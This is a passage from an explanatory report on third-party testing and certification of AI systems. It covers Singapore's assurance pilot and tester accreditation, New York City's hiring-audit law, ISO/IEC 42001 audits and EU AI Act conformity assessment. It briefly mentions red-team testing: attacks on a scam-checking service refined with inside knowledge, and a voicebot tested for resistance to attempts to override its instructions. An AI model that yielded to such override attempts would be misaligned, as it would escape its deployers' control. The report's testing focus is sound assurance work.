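AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Agentic AI Systems in the Real World*, an account of an industry event, says step-by-step logging is needed from the start. The most dependable logs come from the tools the agent uses. If the payment system records every command it receives, the tester can compare that record with the agent's log and the bank's list of refunds. A refund that appears in only one of them needs an explanation. Detailed logs also contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, so the shop has to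 restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them.

A company that can't test or log an agent well enough can give it less power. At the same event, Anup Kumar of IBM said that most of its clients in the region were keen on agents that call tools and work through several steps, but were limiting the agents' autonomy for now. The shop could let its agent prepare refunds and have staff send them. This would save less labour, but staff would have the chance to reject a mistaken refund before it went out.

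## Using an independent tester

The shop with the refund agent could do all of this testing itself, since its staff know the payment system and can read every log. But they built the agent and may be in a hurry to launch it, so a customer or regulator will probably trust an outsider's results more. Governments have tried several ways to get more outside testing. Singapore matches companies with testers and accredits some of them, the United Kingdom is trying to turn AI assurance into a profession, and New York City requires independent audits of some hiring software.

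### What an outsider adds

People who build a system tend to test it for the problems they already have in mind. The developer who wrote the shop's $100 approval rule would probably check that the agent asks before refunding $180, but might not think to test two refunds of $90. An outsider doesn't share the developer's assumptions, and a specialist firm has often seen similar systems fail. It may also own test material that no single client would pay to build. For example, the testing company Asenion drew on a library of 50,000 CVs to test a hiring agent, according to AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally*.

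Outsiders usually know less about the subject, though. Resaro tested LawNet AI, which answers lawyers' research questions, for the Singapore Academy of Law. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* warns that a general-purpose test can miss failures that a legal expert would catch immediately, because newer decisions can supersede older cases. A small change in a question's wording can also change the correct answer. The client's experts therefore have to help write the answer key, which gives the client some influence over a test that is supposed to be independent.

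### How much the tester can see

Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, has an application that summarises reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples and recommends follow-up checks for each patient. The table shows what a tester could learn about such an application at each of three levels of access.

| Access | What the tester can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether the summary and recommendation match a doctor's | Where an error arose, or whether a right answer was luck |
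| Components and logs | Whether the application extracted the right facts and applied the medical guideline to them correctly | How doctors use the recommendation |
| Internal documents and staff | How often doctors overrule the application, and what earlier tests found | Anything the hospital never recorded |

The hospital began by testing the application's final outputs. Its tester, SoftServe, then added two checks inside the application, according to the AI Verify Foundation. One compared the extracted facts with an expert's list. The other used the guideline's decision tree to work out which recommendation followed from those facts. If the application extracted "two polyps" instead of "three", for example, the first check would catch the error that led to the wrong recommendation.

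Inside knowledge makes attacks more effective. Advai refined its attacks on CheckMate, the scam-checking service, once it knew how the service passed work from one step to the next. Most scammers wouldn't have that information, so a test report should state how much the tester knew about the system.

Companies often hesitate to give testers this access. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists several reasons: they want to protect commercial secrets, they put delivery first, or they don't realise how risky their systems are. They may also fear sharing too much when nobody has specified what the tester needs.

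Independent testers sometimes face technical obstacles. Asenion could reach one main feature of the hiring agent, Savos, only by logging in as a user, because its developer, impress.ai, had not built an interface for testing. The two companies had to write extra code. Asenion spent about 120 hours on the project and impress.ai about 100, and they spent roughly a third of that time setting up and connecting the systems.

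### Who pays the tester

The company under test usually chooses and pays the tester. The tester could lose its next contract if its report is harsh, so it has a reason to be lenient. Without falsifying anything, it can write easier prompts, leave an awkward risk out of scope or count borderline answers as safe. The company can also ask several firms for proposals and pick the one whose plan looks least likely to cause trouble.

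ISO/IEC's vocabulary determines whether a test is first-party by whom the tester acts for and who controls the work, so payment alone does not make a test first-party. But if the client selects the prompts, restricts the tester's access and edits the report, the test is effectively first-party.

Selling other services makes the conflict worse. Asenion supplied training materials that impress.ai used for its entire organisation, and the companies plan to keep working together on assurance. This may well have improved the product, but a later test by Asenion would partly assess the effects of its own advice.

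The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Under that system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

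The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of who pays. Rechecking a chimney is also easier than rechecking a chatbot that changes every month. Still, AI testers face much the same temptation, and their clients have more ways to influence the result because AI testing rarely has a legal limit or a standard instrument.

### Singapore's assurance pilot

Singapore set out to learn how outside testing works in practice with its Global AI Assurance Pilot. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched it in February 2025 and brought together 17 deployers and 16 testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation set five ground rules:

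1. The application had to use at least one large language model or multimodal model (one that handles images, audio or video as well as text).
2. It had to be live or intended to go live, so experiments did not qualify.
3. The work had to be technical testing, not a check of processes.
4. The tester had to examine the application and not just the underlying model.
5. The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

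About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest in eight other places, including Germany, Taiwan and the United States. Nine applications were in full use, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. Twelve served an organisation's own staff, and twelve had a person in the workflow who could catch mistakes.

Participants found it harder to decide what to test than to run the tests, because the risks depended so much on context. Synapxe, which runs a public health chatbot, worried about unsafe content on subjects such as mental health and alcohol. Standard Chartered worried that its email generator would break the rules on investment advice. Fourtitude, a software company, worried that its customer service chatbot would offend religious or racial sensitivities in Malaysia. Only five of the 17 tests used standard benchmarks, mostly for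 general risks such as toxic content. AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025) concludes that fixed or universal test sets can't capture how a real application behaves in its context.

The table shows how many of the 17 projects ran into each practical difficulty.

| Difficulty | Projects |
|---|---|
| Finding or generating relevant test data | 13 |
| Connecting to the application, or getting fast enough responses from it | 5 |
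| Confidentiality, privacy or security limits | 5 |
| Too little information about steps inside the application | 4 |
| Getting time with subject experts | 4 |
| Getting the same result twice | 3 |

Even organisations with plenty of past records had trouble with test data. Changi General Hospital had historical patient records, but someone had to annotate them before software could use them as an answer key. Other deployers had few past cases, so their testers had to generate realistic ones.

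Ten testers used their own testing platforms, which were difficult to install inside a deployer's network in the time available. The testers could still work from outside the network if the application accepted external connections or the deployer shared suitably anonymised data. In at least two projects, the deployer gave the tester access to a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

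Deployers generally knew to involve experts early, but they underestimated how much time the experts would need. For example, a doctor has to tell the tester that a colonoscopy summary could be useless if it leaves out the number of polyps, even if it is otherwise complete. To reduce some of this work, AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) suggests having the application cite the source text for each fact, so that a reviewer doesn't have to search for it.

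Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours, spread over two to four weeks. That is manageable for a bank or a hospital, but a few took hundreds of hours.

The pilot provides good evidence of what makes outside testing difficult, but little evidence that it makes applications safer. The deployers chose to take part, nobody ran the same tests in-house for comparison, and the organisers did not collect the scores. Some testers also wanted to keep their methods confidential, which makes it hard for buyers to compare testers' work.

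### The Sandbox and its published cases

The pilot became an ongoing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. It mainly provides guidance and introductions, whereas sandboxes in other fields often let companies try new products under relaxed rules. According to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), tests last at most three months and participants get no regulatory approval. Regulators may observe unless the company objects.

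According to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the results stay between the deployer and the tester unless they agree to share them. The organisers charge nothing for their help, but testers may charge fees or use a test to win business, particularly if they have already done one for free. The organisers were also working on paying part of the deployer's fees, but the deployer would still choose the tester, so the conflict of interest would remain.

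By May 2026 the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That figure appears to include the pilot, since the foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026.

The published cases describe risks, test designs, costs and lessons, but participants do not have to reveal their results. One of the more informative cases covers a voicebot that plays a patient so that medical students at Nanyang Technological University can practise interviewing. AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* describes how the testing firm Knovel Engineering asked it 29 clinical questions in warm, neutral and curt voices, in English and Chinese. The voicebot behaved the same whatever the tone, which is a drawback in a tool meant to teach empathy.

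The university then improved the voicebot, and Knovel tested it again. The updates had made it better at resisting attempts to override its instructions but less stable in handling the two languages. With only one round of testing, the university would have had a report on a version it no longer used and no warning about the new fault. The work took Knovel 30 days, partly because people did much of the testing by hand.

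Cases like this help other companies plan their own tests. But they can't show how often outside testers find serious problems, because a company that expects an embarrassing result can stay out of the Sandbox.

### Accrediting the testers

A hospital that wants to hire a tester has few ways to tell a good one from a bad one. There was no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm, as EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) explains, so the AI Verify Foundation created the AI Tester Accreditation Programme. It announced the programme in May 2026 and launched it on 14 October. The programme is for firms that test generative AI applications as a service, and selling testing software is not enough to qualify. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* gives these criteria:

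| Area | What the firm has to show |
|---|---|
| Technical competence | It can carry out the specific tests it claims to offer, judged against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit |
| Good standing | It has a relevant track record and is committed to doing business in Singapore |
| Finances | It is financially sustainable |
| Operations | It has the staff and systems to do the work |
| Business scope | Its declared business matches what it can do |

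Firms pay no application or accreditation fee. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which firms have to apply for renewal and meet any new criteria. The short period makes sense because a firm that was good at testing chatbots last year may know little about testing agents.

Five firms gained accreditation at the launch: Resaro, Vulcan, AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering and PwC's Singapore business. According to AsiaOne, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, stressed that each firm is accredited only for particular kinds of testing. A hospital worried about data leaks, for example, should check that a firm is accredited to test for them.

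All five firms had taken part in the 2025 pilot, which gave them relevant experience but also meant that the foundation was assessing firms it had already worked with. Resaro was among the participants who had called for accreditation. This doesn't make the five a bad choice, but the programme will be more convincing once it has accredited firms with no such history or rejected some applicants.

The foundation expressly rules out several conclusions that a buyer might draw from accreditation:

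- It does not guarantee or certify that a tested system is completely safe or free of risk.
- An assessment covers a defined set of risks. New risks, differences in how a company deploys the system, and problems in its connections to other companies' systems may fall outside it.
- An assessment applies to the system as it was at the time. Later changes are not covered.
- The organisation that buys the system remains responsible for deciding which risks to accept and for adding safeguards.

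The criteria also don't include independence. ISO/IEC's definition of accreditation includes impartiality as well as competence, but a firm could apparently meet all five of Singapore's criteria and still test a product it had helped design. At an event in May 2026, Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion said accreditation lets testing companies prove their independence. The published criteria don't support that claim, so buyers need to ask testers about their independence themselves.

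Other organisations accredit testers for narrower work. CREST, an international cybersecurity non-profit, has opened an accreditation for firms that test the security of generative AI, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*.

### The United Kingdom's plan for a profession

The UK government looked at the same problem in September 2025 and decided to start with people instead of firms. It counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, but independent testers and auditors made up a relatively small part of it, and the quality of their services was unclear. Some certificates for AI assurance skills already existed, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

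The government weighed three ways to raise quality:

| Route | What it would assess | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | Individuals' skills and conduct | It needs training courses and agreed skills that do not yet exist |
| Certification of processes | A method, such as a bias audit | It can be slow and expensive, and might suggest agreement on methods where there is none |
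| Accreditation of firms | An organisation's competence, impartiality and consistency | Firms offer such varied services that general requirements are hard to write |

It chose professional certification as the most promising route in the near term, probably starting with auditors, and set aside the other two routes until the market matures. The worry about cost came from cybersecurity, where one certification process took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the expense.

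Singapore avoided the main drawback of accrediting firms by accrediting only technical testing of generative AI applications, and it had already published a guide to judge that work against. The UK wanted a scheme for all AI assurance, from technical tests to governance reviews, which is much harder to put into one set of requirements. The UK's approach of certifying individuals does help with independence, because a professional body can discipline members who give in to a client. But an employee who loses a contract by being strict may suffer for it long before the professional body hears about it, so certifying individuals works best if their firms are also under some pressure to behave well.

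Progress has been slow. A consortium led by BCS, the professional body for computing, started work only in June 2026. Its members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should produce in its first year, including a framework of skills, a voluntary code of ethics that covers independence, a process for registering professionals, and a list of the information assurers need from clients.

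This work was still under way in September 2026, according to *One year on* (2026) by techUK, a technology trade association. techUK noted that the sector had no agreed skills framework and no professional body to uphold standards. The National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement to develop better ways of measuring AI systems. An £11 million fund for new assurance methods, which the government had planned to open in spring 2026, was apparently only just opening. Britain does not yet have the kind of register the government has in mind, where a hospital, for example, could look up an AI auditor.

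### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires independent audits of software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

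The audit is narrow and does not cover age or disability. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from each group, or how often they score above the median, and calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law has no pass mark, so it does not stop an employer from using a tool with a ratio of 0.5, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Auditors normally need records of real candidates, but they can use test data if there are too few of these. Asenion used artificial CVs for its audit of Savos.

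The city's independence rules bar people from auditing a tool if they helped to develop, distribute or use it, or if they work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor may still choose the auditor and pay for the audit.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check, from a job applicant's point of view, whether each of 391 employers had published an audit and a notice. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices from 13 (3.3 per cent).

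These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have decided that the law did not apply to them, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. An employer whose recruiters consider a score alongside a CV and an interview can conclude that it is exempt and doesn't have to tell anyone. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one.

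Employers' discretion also skews which audits are published. Nearly all of those in the study reported impact ratios above 0.8, the level in the four-fifths rule. Suppose 200 employers use hiring software, and the ratio is above 0.8 for 120 of them. If half of these publish their audits, but only 5 per cent of the other 80 do, the public will see 60 audits with ratios above 0.8 and 4 without. About 94 per cent of the published audits will be above 0.8, compared with 60 per cent if every employer published.

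An employer whose audit shows a poor ratio has a strong reason not to publish it, since a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination case. The fines for not publishing are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so the fines can add up, but only if someone notices that the audit is missing.

Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) found related problems when they interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. Industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of the software so far that most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

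The city did little to find violations itself. The Office of the New York State Comptroller, which audits public bodies, examined the work of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring software, three-quarters of their test calls were misdirected. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

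A system based on complaints was unlikely to work here because applicants rarely know that software has scored them, and the employer may not have given them the notice that should tell them.

Better rules could probably fix much of this. The city could extend the law to any tool that influences a hiring decision, and require employers who claim an exemption to register the tool and give their reasons. If the register were public, researchers could tell exempt employers from those that had ignored the law. Inspectors could check a random sample of employers each year without waiting for complaints, and the law could require vendors to give auditors the data they need. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that assigning auditors to employers and rechecking their work would also help.

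These changes would produce more audits and more honest ones, but would not make them more useful to applicants. An accurate ratio of 0.5 would still have no direct consequence under this law, and the ratio does not measure whether the tool can recognise a good candidate. Legislators would have to decide separately what else to measure and what should happen after a bad result. New York's experience is therefore strong evidence against compulsory audits with wide exemptions and little enforcement, but much weaker evidence against compulsory audits in general.

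### What to settle before testing starts

A buyer of testing services does not need to wait for better laws. It can deal with many of these problems in the contract, which should settle:

- the version of the system, the risks to test, the pass mark, and who approves the answer key
- which components, logs, documents and staff the tester can use, and how it will protect and delete personal data
- how many hours the buyer's own experts will contribute
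- a fee that does not depend on the result, and a declaration of any other work the tester does for the buyer or the system's supplier
- how quickly the tester must report a severe failure, and to whom
- who receives the full report, and whether the tester can publicly correct a misleading summary of it
- the price and extent of a retest after repairs, and which later changes require a new test

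## Certification and legal conformity assessment

A testing contract helps only the buyer who signs it, whereas many customers can rely on a single certificate. What they can conclude depends on what the certifier examined. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers an organisation's policies and working methods. The CE marking that EU law will require for high-risk AI covers a particular system, but the company that built the system often assesses it itself.

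### What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes through which an organisation directs its AI work. The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024).

Suppose a hospital wants a certificate that covers its patient chatbot. The table shows what auditors could ask for.

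| Part of the standard | Evidence from the hospital |
|---|---|
| Scope | A document that sets out which activities and AI systems the management system covers |
| Leadership | An AI policy from top management, and named people with the authority to carry it out |
| Risk assessment | The possible consequences of wrong advice, and management's approval of the risk that remains |
| Impact assessment | Effects on patients and society, including those of foreseeable misuse |
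| Objectives | Targets, measurable where practicable, and the results |
| Competence | Proof that the staff involved have suitable training or experience |
| Evaluation | Monitoring data, internal audits and management reviews |
| Improvement | Records of what went wrong, why, and what the hospital changed |

An annex lists 38 controls, which are measures for reducing risk, such as recording where data came from or giving outsiders a way to report harm. The hospital doesn't have to adopt them all. It writes a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it needs and justifies what it has included and left out. The control on testing requires the hospital to document how it will verify and validate the chatbot and to specify criteria, but the hospital chooses the methods and the pass mark.

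The audit has two stages. In the first, auditors read the documents to judge how well the management system is designed and whether the hospital is ready for a full audit. This stage typically takes one or two days, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework*. In the second, they interview staff, observe work and examine records to find out whether the hospital follows its own rules. An auditor might ask a nurse how to report a wrong answer from the chatbot, then trace an earlier report through to the correction.

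Auditors see only a sample of the evidence. The rules call for them to choose that sample based on risk, so a chatbot that advises patients should get more attention than a tool that books meeting rooms. If the hospital ran 40 AI systems and auditors picked five at random instead, they would have an 88 per cent chance of missing the chatbot.

A major failure to meet a requirement blocks the certificate until the hospital corrects it and the certifier verifies the fix. For a minor failure, an acceptable plan for fixing it is enough. The certifier returns at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit, and audits the whole management system again in the third year.

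A certificate can cover only a small part of a large company. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced in November 2024 that it had a certificate for four named services, including Amazon Bedrock and Amazon Transcribe. Its first surveillance audit, a year later, produced no findings. A customer who uses a different AWS service can't assume that the certificate covers it.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of certifiers

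In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form from India's national accreditor of certifiers, sets out the clauses of both.

The independence rules for certifiers are much stricter than Singapore's published criteria for accrediting AI testers. A certifier must not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits. It may lecture at a public course but not train a client's staff in-house. During an audit it may point out room for improvement but not recommend a particular solution. A staff member who has advised a client usually waits two years before taking part in that client's audit. The people who carried out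 the audit must not decide on the certificate.

The client still chooses and pays the certifier, so the incentive that distorted pollution audits in Gujarat remains. A certifier must show that commercial pressure doesn't compromise its impartiality, but one that has shown this on paper may still hesitate to issue a harsh finding that could lose it a large client.

Each auditor needs:

- an education equivalent to university level
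- four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of working with AI
- 24 hours of training in auditing AI management systems
- recent experience of at least ten audit days or three management system audits

One year of experience with AI does little to prepare an auditor to judge whether a hospital has tested a medical chatbot properly. The rules partly compensate by requiring the audit team as a whole to understand the technology and the client's sector. A team leader normally needs experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had any when the standard came out, so information security audits can count instead for up to two years after 2025.

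Clients may withhold source code, raw data and other sensitive material from the auditors. The certifier must then decide whether it can still audit the client adequately. If it can't, the audit must wait until the client grants access.

### Who checks the certifiers

National accreditors oversee the certifiers. The Singapore Accreditation Council opened applications for accreditation on 17 February 2025 (*Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*, 2025), five months before ISO/IEC 42006 was final. The council therefore planned to assess certifiers against the final draft of that standard and update its criteria later. Singapore has since adopted the finished text as a national standard, *SS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (Singapore Standards eShop, 2025).

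In the United Kingdom, UKAS accredited BSI as its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 in November 2025. BSI, the national standards body, already had accreditation from the Dutch authority (BSI, 2025). JASANZ, the joint accreditor for Australia and New Zealand, gave its first accreditation for the standard to Intertek SAI Global (JASANZ, *Celebrating out first AI Management System Accreditation*).

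Accreditors oversee certifiers partly by reviewing their documents. On the Indian form, the certifier lists which of its documents covers each clause, and the accreditor's assessors mark Yes or No and add comments. A certifier with excellent procedures can still send a careless auditor, which is a weakness of any process check. Accreditors can also watch an audit in progress, which gives them better evidence.

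Unaccredited firms are free to sell certificates. BSI refers to fears of a "wild west" of unchecked providers, though it has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells accredited certificates. Before relying on a certificate, a buyer can easily check which body accredited the firm by asking the firm and confirming the answer with that body.

### Does the certificate reveal how a system behaves?

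Even a rigorous audit may reveal little about the system, because the organisation sets its own targets. Suppose one hospital aims for 99 per cent safe answers from its chatbot and achieves 97, while another aims for 90 and achieves 91. Only the first would have to explain a missed target to its auditors, although the second hospital's chatbot gives unsafe answers three times as often. Both hospitals could obtain certificates, which would not show the scores.

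A certificate is reasonable evidence that an organisation looks for failures and corrects them, but very weak evidence of how often its systems fail. Auditors have to determine whether the organisation has achieved its objectives and whether its management system is effective. The audit team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to the part of the management system that failed. If patients had complained that a hospital's chatbot gave wrong fasting times and the hospital had ignored them, a competent audit should find this out. A test of the chatbot alone would not, because it doesn't measure what staff do about the chatbot's mistakes.

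NABCB's form requires each certificate to carry a statement that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Certifiers must also stop clients from implying that a management system certificate covers a product.

Publicity can blur the distinction between certifying a company's management system and testing its software. WPH Digital (2026), a Singapore company, announced that it was the first in the world with "ISO 42001 certification for AI Systems in the oil and gas industry". BSI (2026), which certified the company, used the phrase "AI certification" in the headline of its own announcement. The text explains that BSI assessed the company against the management system standard, but someone who reads only the headline could easily think that BSI had tested the company's software.

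A certifier can combine the two kinds of assessment. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) explains that a scheme for certifying AI products can include an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating the same checks, although someone still has to assess the product.

### A proposed standard for testing generative AI

Auditors could judge a hospital's chatbot tests more easily if there were an agreed way to run them. Singapore has proposed a standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming. *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), by IMDA and EnterpriseSG, the government agency that supports businesses and standards, announced the proposal on 20 April, as experts from more than 35 national standards bodies met in Singapore. The proposal builds on the AI Verify toolkit, the Starter Kit and the Sandbox, and aims to make test results easier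 to reproduce and compare.

BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* is scoped to systems that take text prompts and return text. It is to cover the assessment of quality, including safety, as well as the interpretation of results and good documentation. It would therefore apply to the hospital's chatbot, but a voicebot or an agent that cancels appointments would fall at least partly outside its scope.

The proposal belongs to a series on testing AI. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-2* (2025) describes which testing techniques suit AI systems and where they fit in a system's life cycle. MLCommons, the industry group behind the AILuminate benchmark, is helping to write part 8 and thinks the central question for that part is what makes a benchmark useful. The group has both expertise and a stake in the answer, since two related standards already cite its benchmarks as examples.

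The document is some way from publication. Voting on the proposal closed on 10 June 2025 (stage 10.60), according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, an entry from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). In mid-2026 ISO listed the project at stage 20.00, meaning that the committee had accepted it, and noted that a working group had prepared a draft. ISO has registered it as a technical specification, a type of document used when a subject is still developing or full agreement is not yet possible, although Singapore calls it an international standard.

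A shared method would not make scores fully comparable if each hospital still wrote its own questions. The published scope also doesn't mention pass marks, so each hospital would probably still have to decide how many failures to accept.

### One hiring system under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates individual systems. Suppose a company wants to sell the hiring model from the earlier fairness example to European employers. Under the Act, the company is the provider and the employers are deployers.

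| Step | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| Classification | Finds that selecting job applicants is on the Act's list of high-risk uses |
| Requirements | Manages risks, checks its data for bias, builds in logging and human oversight, writes instructions, and reaches an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Technical file | Documents the design, data, metrics, limits and monitoring plan, with dated and signed test reports |
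| Assessment | Checks its own work, a procedure the Act calls internal control |
| Declaration | Signs an EU declaration of conformity and keeps it, with the file, for ten years |
| Marking | Adds the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database |
| Monitoring | Collects data on how the system performs in use, and reports serious incidents to the authorities |
| Reassessment | Repeats the assessment after a substantial modification |

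The provider might try to avoid these requirements at the first step by claiming an exemption. The Act exempts listed systems that do not pose a significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs into a standard format might qualify, but the hiring model would not, because it profiles people and the Act always treats listed systems that do so as high-risk.

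Under internal control, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the technical file to judge whether the hiring model meets them too, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match the file. No outsider has to see the file before the product goes on sale.

The Act sets no numerical pass mark for accuracy or fairness. The hiring model finds 65 per cent of qualified applicants in each group, but group B's selection rate is only 70 per cent of group A's. A provider could present the first figure as its main evidence of fairness, but it would still have to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. A careful provider would report both figures in its file and explain why they differ.

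This is still more demanding than a voluntary self-assessment such as AI Verify's. Answering Yes too readily on a voluntary checklist may embarrass a company, but a provider that breaks its duties under the AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for smaller companies). Authorities can also demand the technical file, which gives the provider a reason to get it right even if nobody reads it at first, though the strength of that reason will depend on how often authorities ask for it.

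### When an outsider has to check

Some systems need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments under EU law. A provider of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can choose internal control only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise a notified body must assess its quality management system and technical documentation. The notified body can examine the training data and run its own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. If other ways of checking are not enough, it can also ask for access to the model.

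AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as many medical devices, goes through the product's existing assessment procedure. If a device already needs a notified body, that body also checks the AI requirements. Software that recommends follow-up after a colonoscopy could therefore get an outside check, while the hiring model would not, even though it may affect far more people.

Providers can't finish these procedures without a notified body, so the supply of these bodies matters. In November 2025, BSI was still under evaluation for designation as a notified body under the AI Act. Its accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 did not give it that status.

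### Changes after the sale

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider that retrains the hiring model every six months doesn't need a new assessment each time if the technical file describes the retraining in advance, including the limits within which performance may change. The provider does need a new assessment if it adds a feature that decides which existing employees to promote.

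A customer, such as an employer, that substantially modifies the hiring model or puts its own name on it legally becomes the provider and takes over the obligations. This closes a loophole, but an employer's software team could take on a provider's duties without realising it.

After a postponement in 2026, the EU AI Act's high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

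### Standards that give a presumption of conformity

The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but leaves the details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They can still challenge the system if they have evidence against it.

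The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. If the provider of the hiring model followed a harmonised standard on record-keeping, for example, its logs would be presumed to comply, but its training data would not. Standards are voluntary, so the provider could use its own methods instead, but it would then have to show why they are good enough. That is harder for a small company than following a published standard.

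The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects: risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025, prEN 18286 on quality management became the first draft to reach public consultation. The delay was one of the main arguments for postponing the high-risk duties, since companies would otherwise have had to comply before they knew what the standards required.

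Europe has adopted ISO/IEC 42001, and Slovenia published its edition of the European version, iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), in May 2026. But adoption does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. For that, the Commission has to cite the standard under the Act.

The two texts also differ in their aims and in how they treat risk. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts the standard's focus on organisational practices with the Act's focus on individual systems and product safety. In ISO/IEC 42001, risk is the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, and an organisation looks for risks that help or hinder its own objectives. It must also consider the effects on people, but management decides how much risk to accept. The AI Act addresses harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a provider can't justify such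 harm by its business objectives. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could reuse many of its procedures and records, but it would still have to assess the hiring model itself.

### South Korea and Malta

South Korea encourages certification without requiring it. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, classifies some AI as "high-impact", including AI used in hiring. Companies that offer such systems must make an effort to obtain verification or certification in advance. Public bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority to verified or certified products. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards and testing organisation, already ran a voluntary certification for trustworthy AI before the law took effect.

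The preference in public purchasing may matter more than the duty to make an effort, which is hard to enforce. A company that sells hiring software to ministries could lose a contract to a certified competitor, while one that sells only to private employers has much less reason to pay for an assessment. The Korean approach therefore probably works best where the state is a large customer, as in health and education.

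In 2019 Malta announced what it described as the world's first national AI certification programme, run by the Malta Digital Innovation Authority. The programme extended a voluntary scheme that Malta had created for blockchain and similar technologies. An applicant describes what its system does in a document called a blueprint, and an independent systems auditor approved by the authority checks the system against the blueprint.

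This is closer to product certification than ISO/IEC 42001 is, because the auditor examines a particular system. However, the applicant writes many of the criteria used to judge it. If the blueprint for a hiring model stated only that the software ranks job applicants consistently, an auditor could confirm this without learning whether the ranking was fair. A customer would need to read the blueprint to know what the certificate covered.

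### What labels do to people's trust

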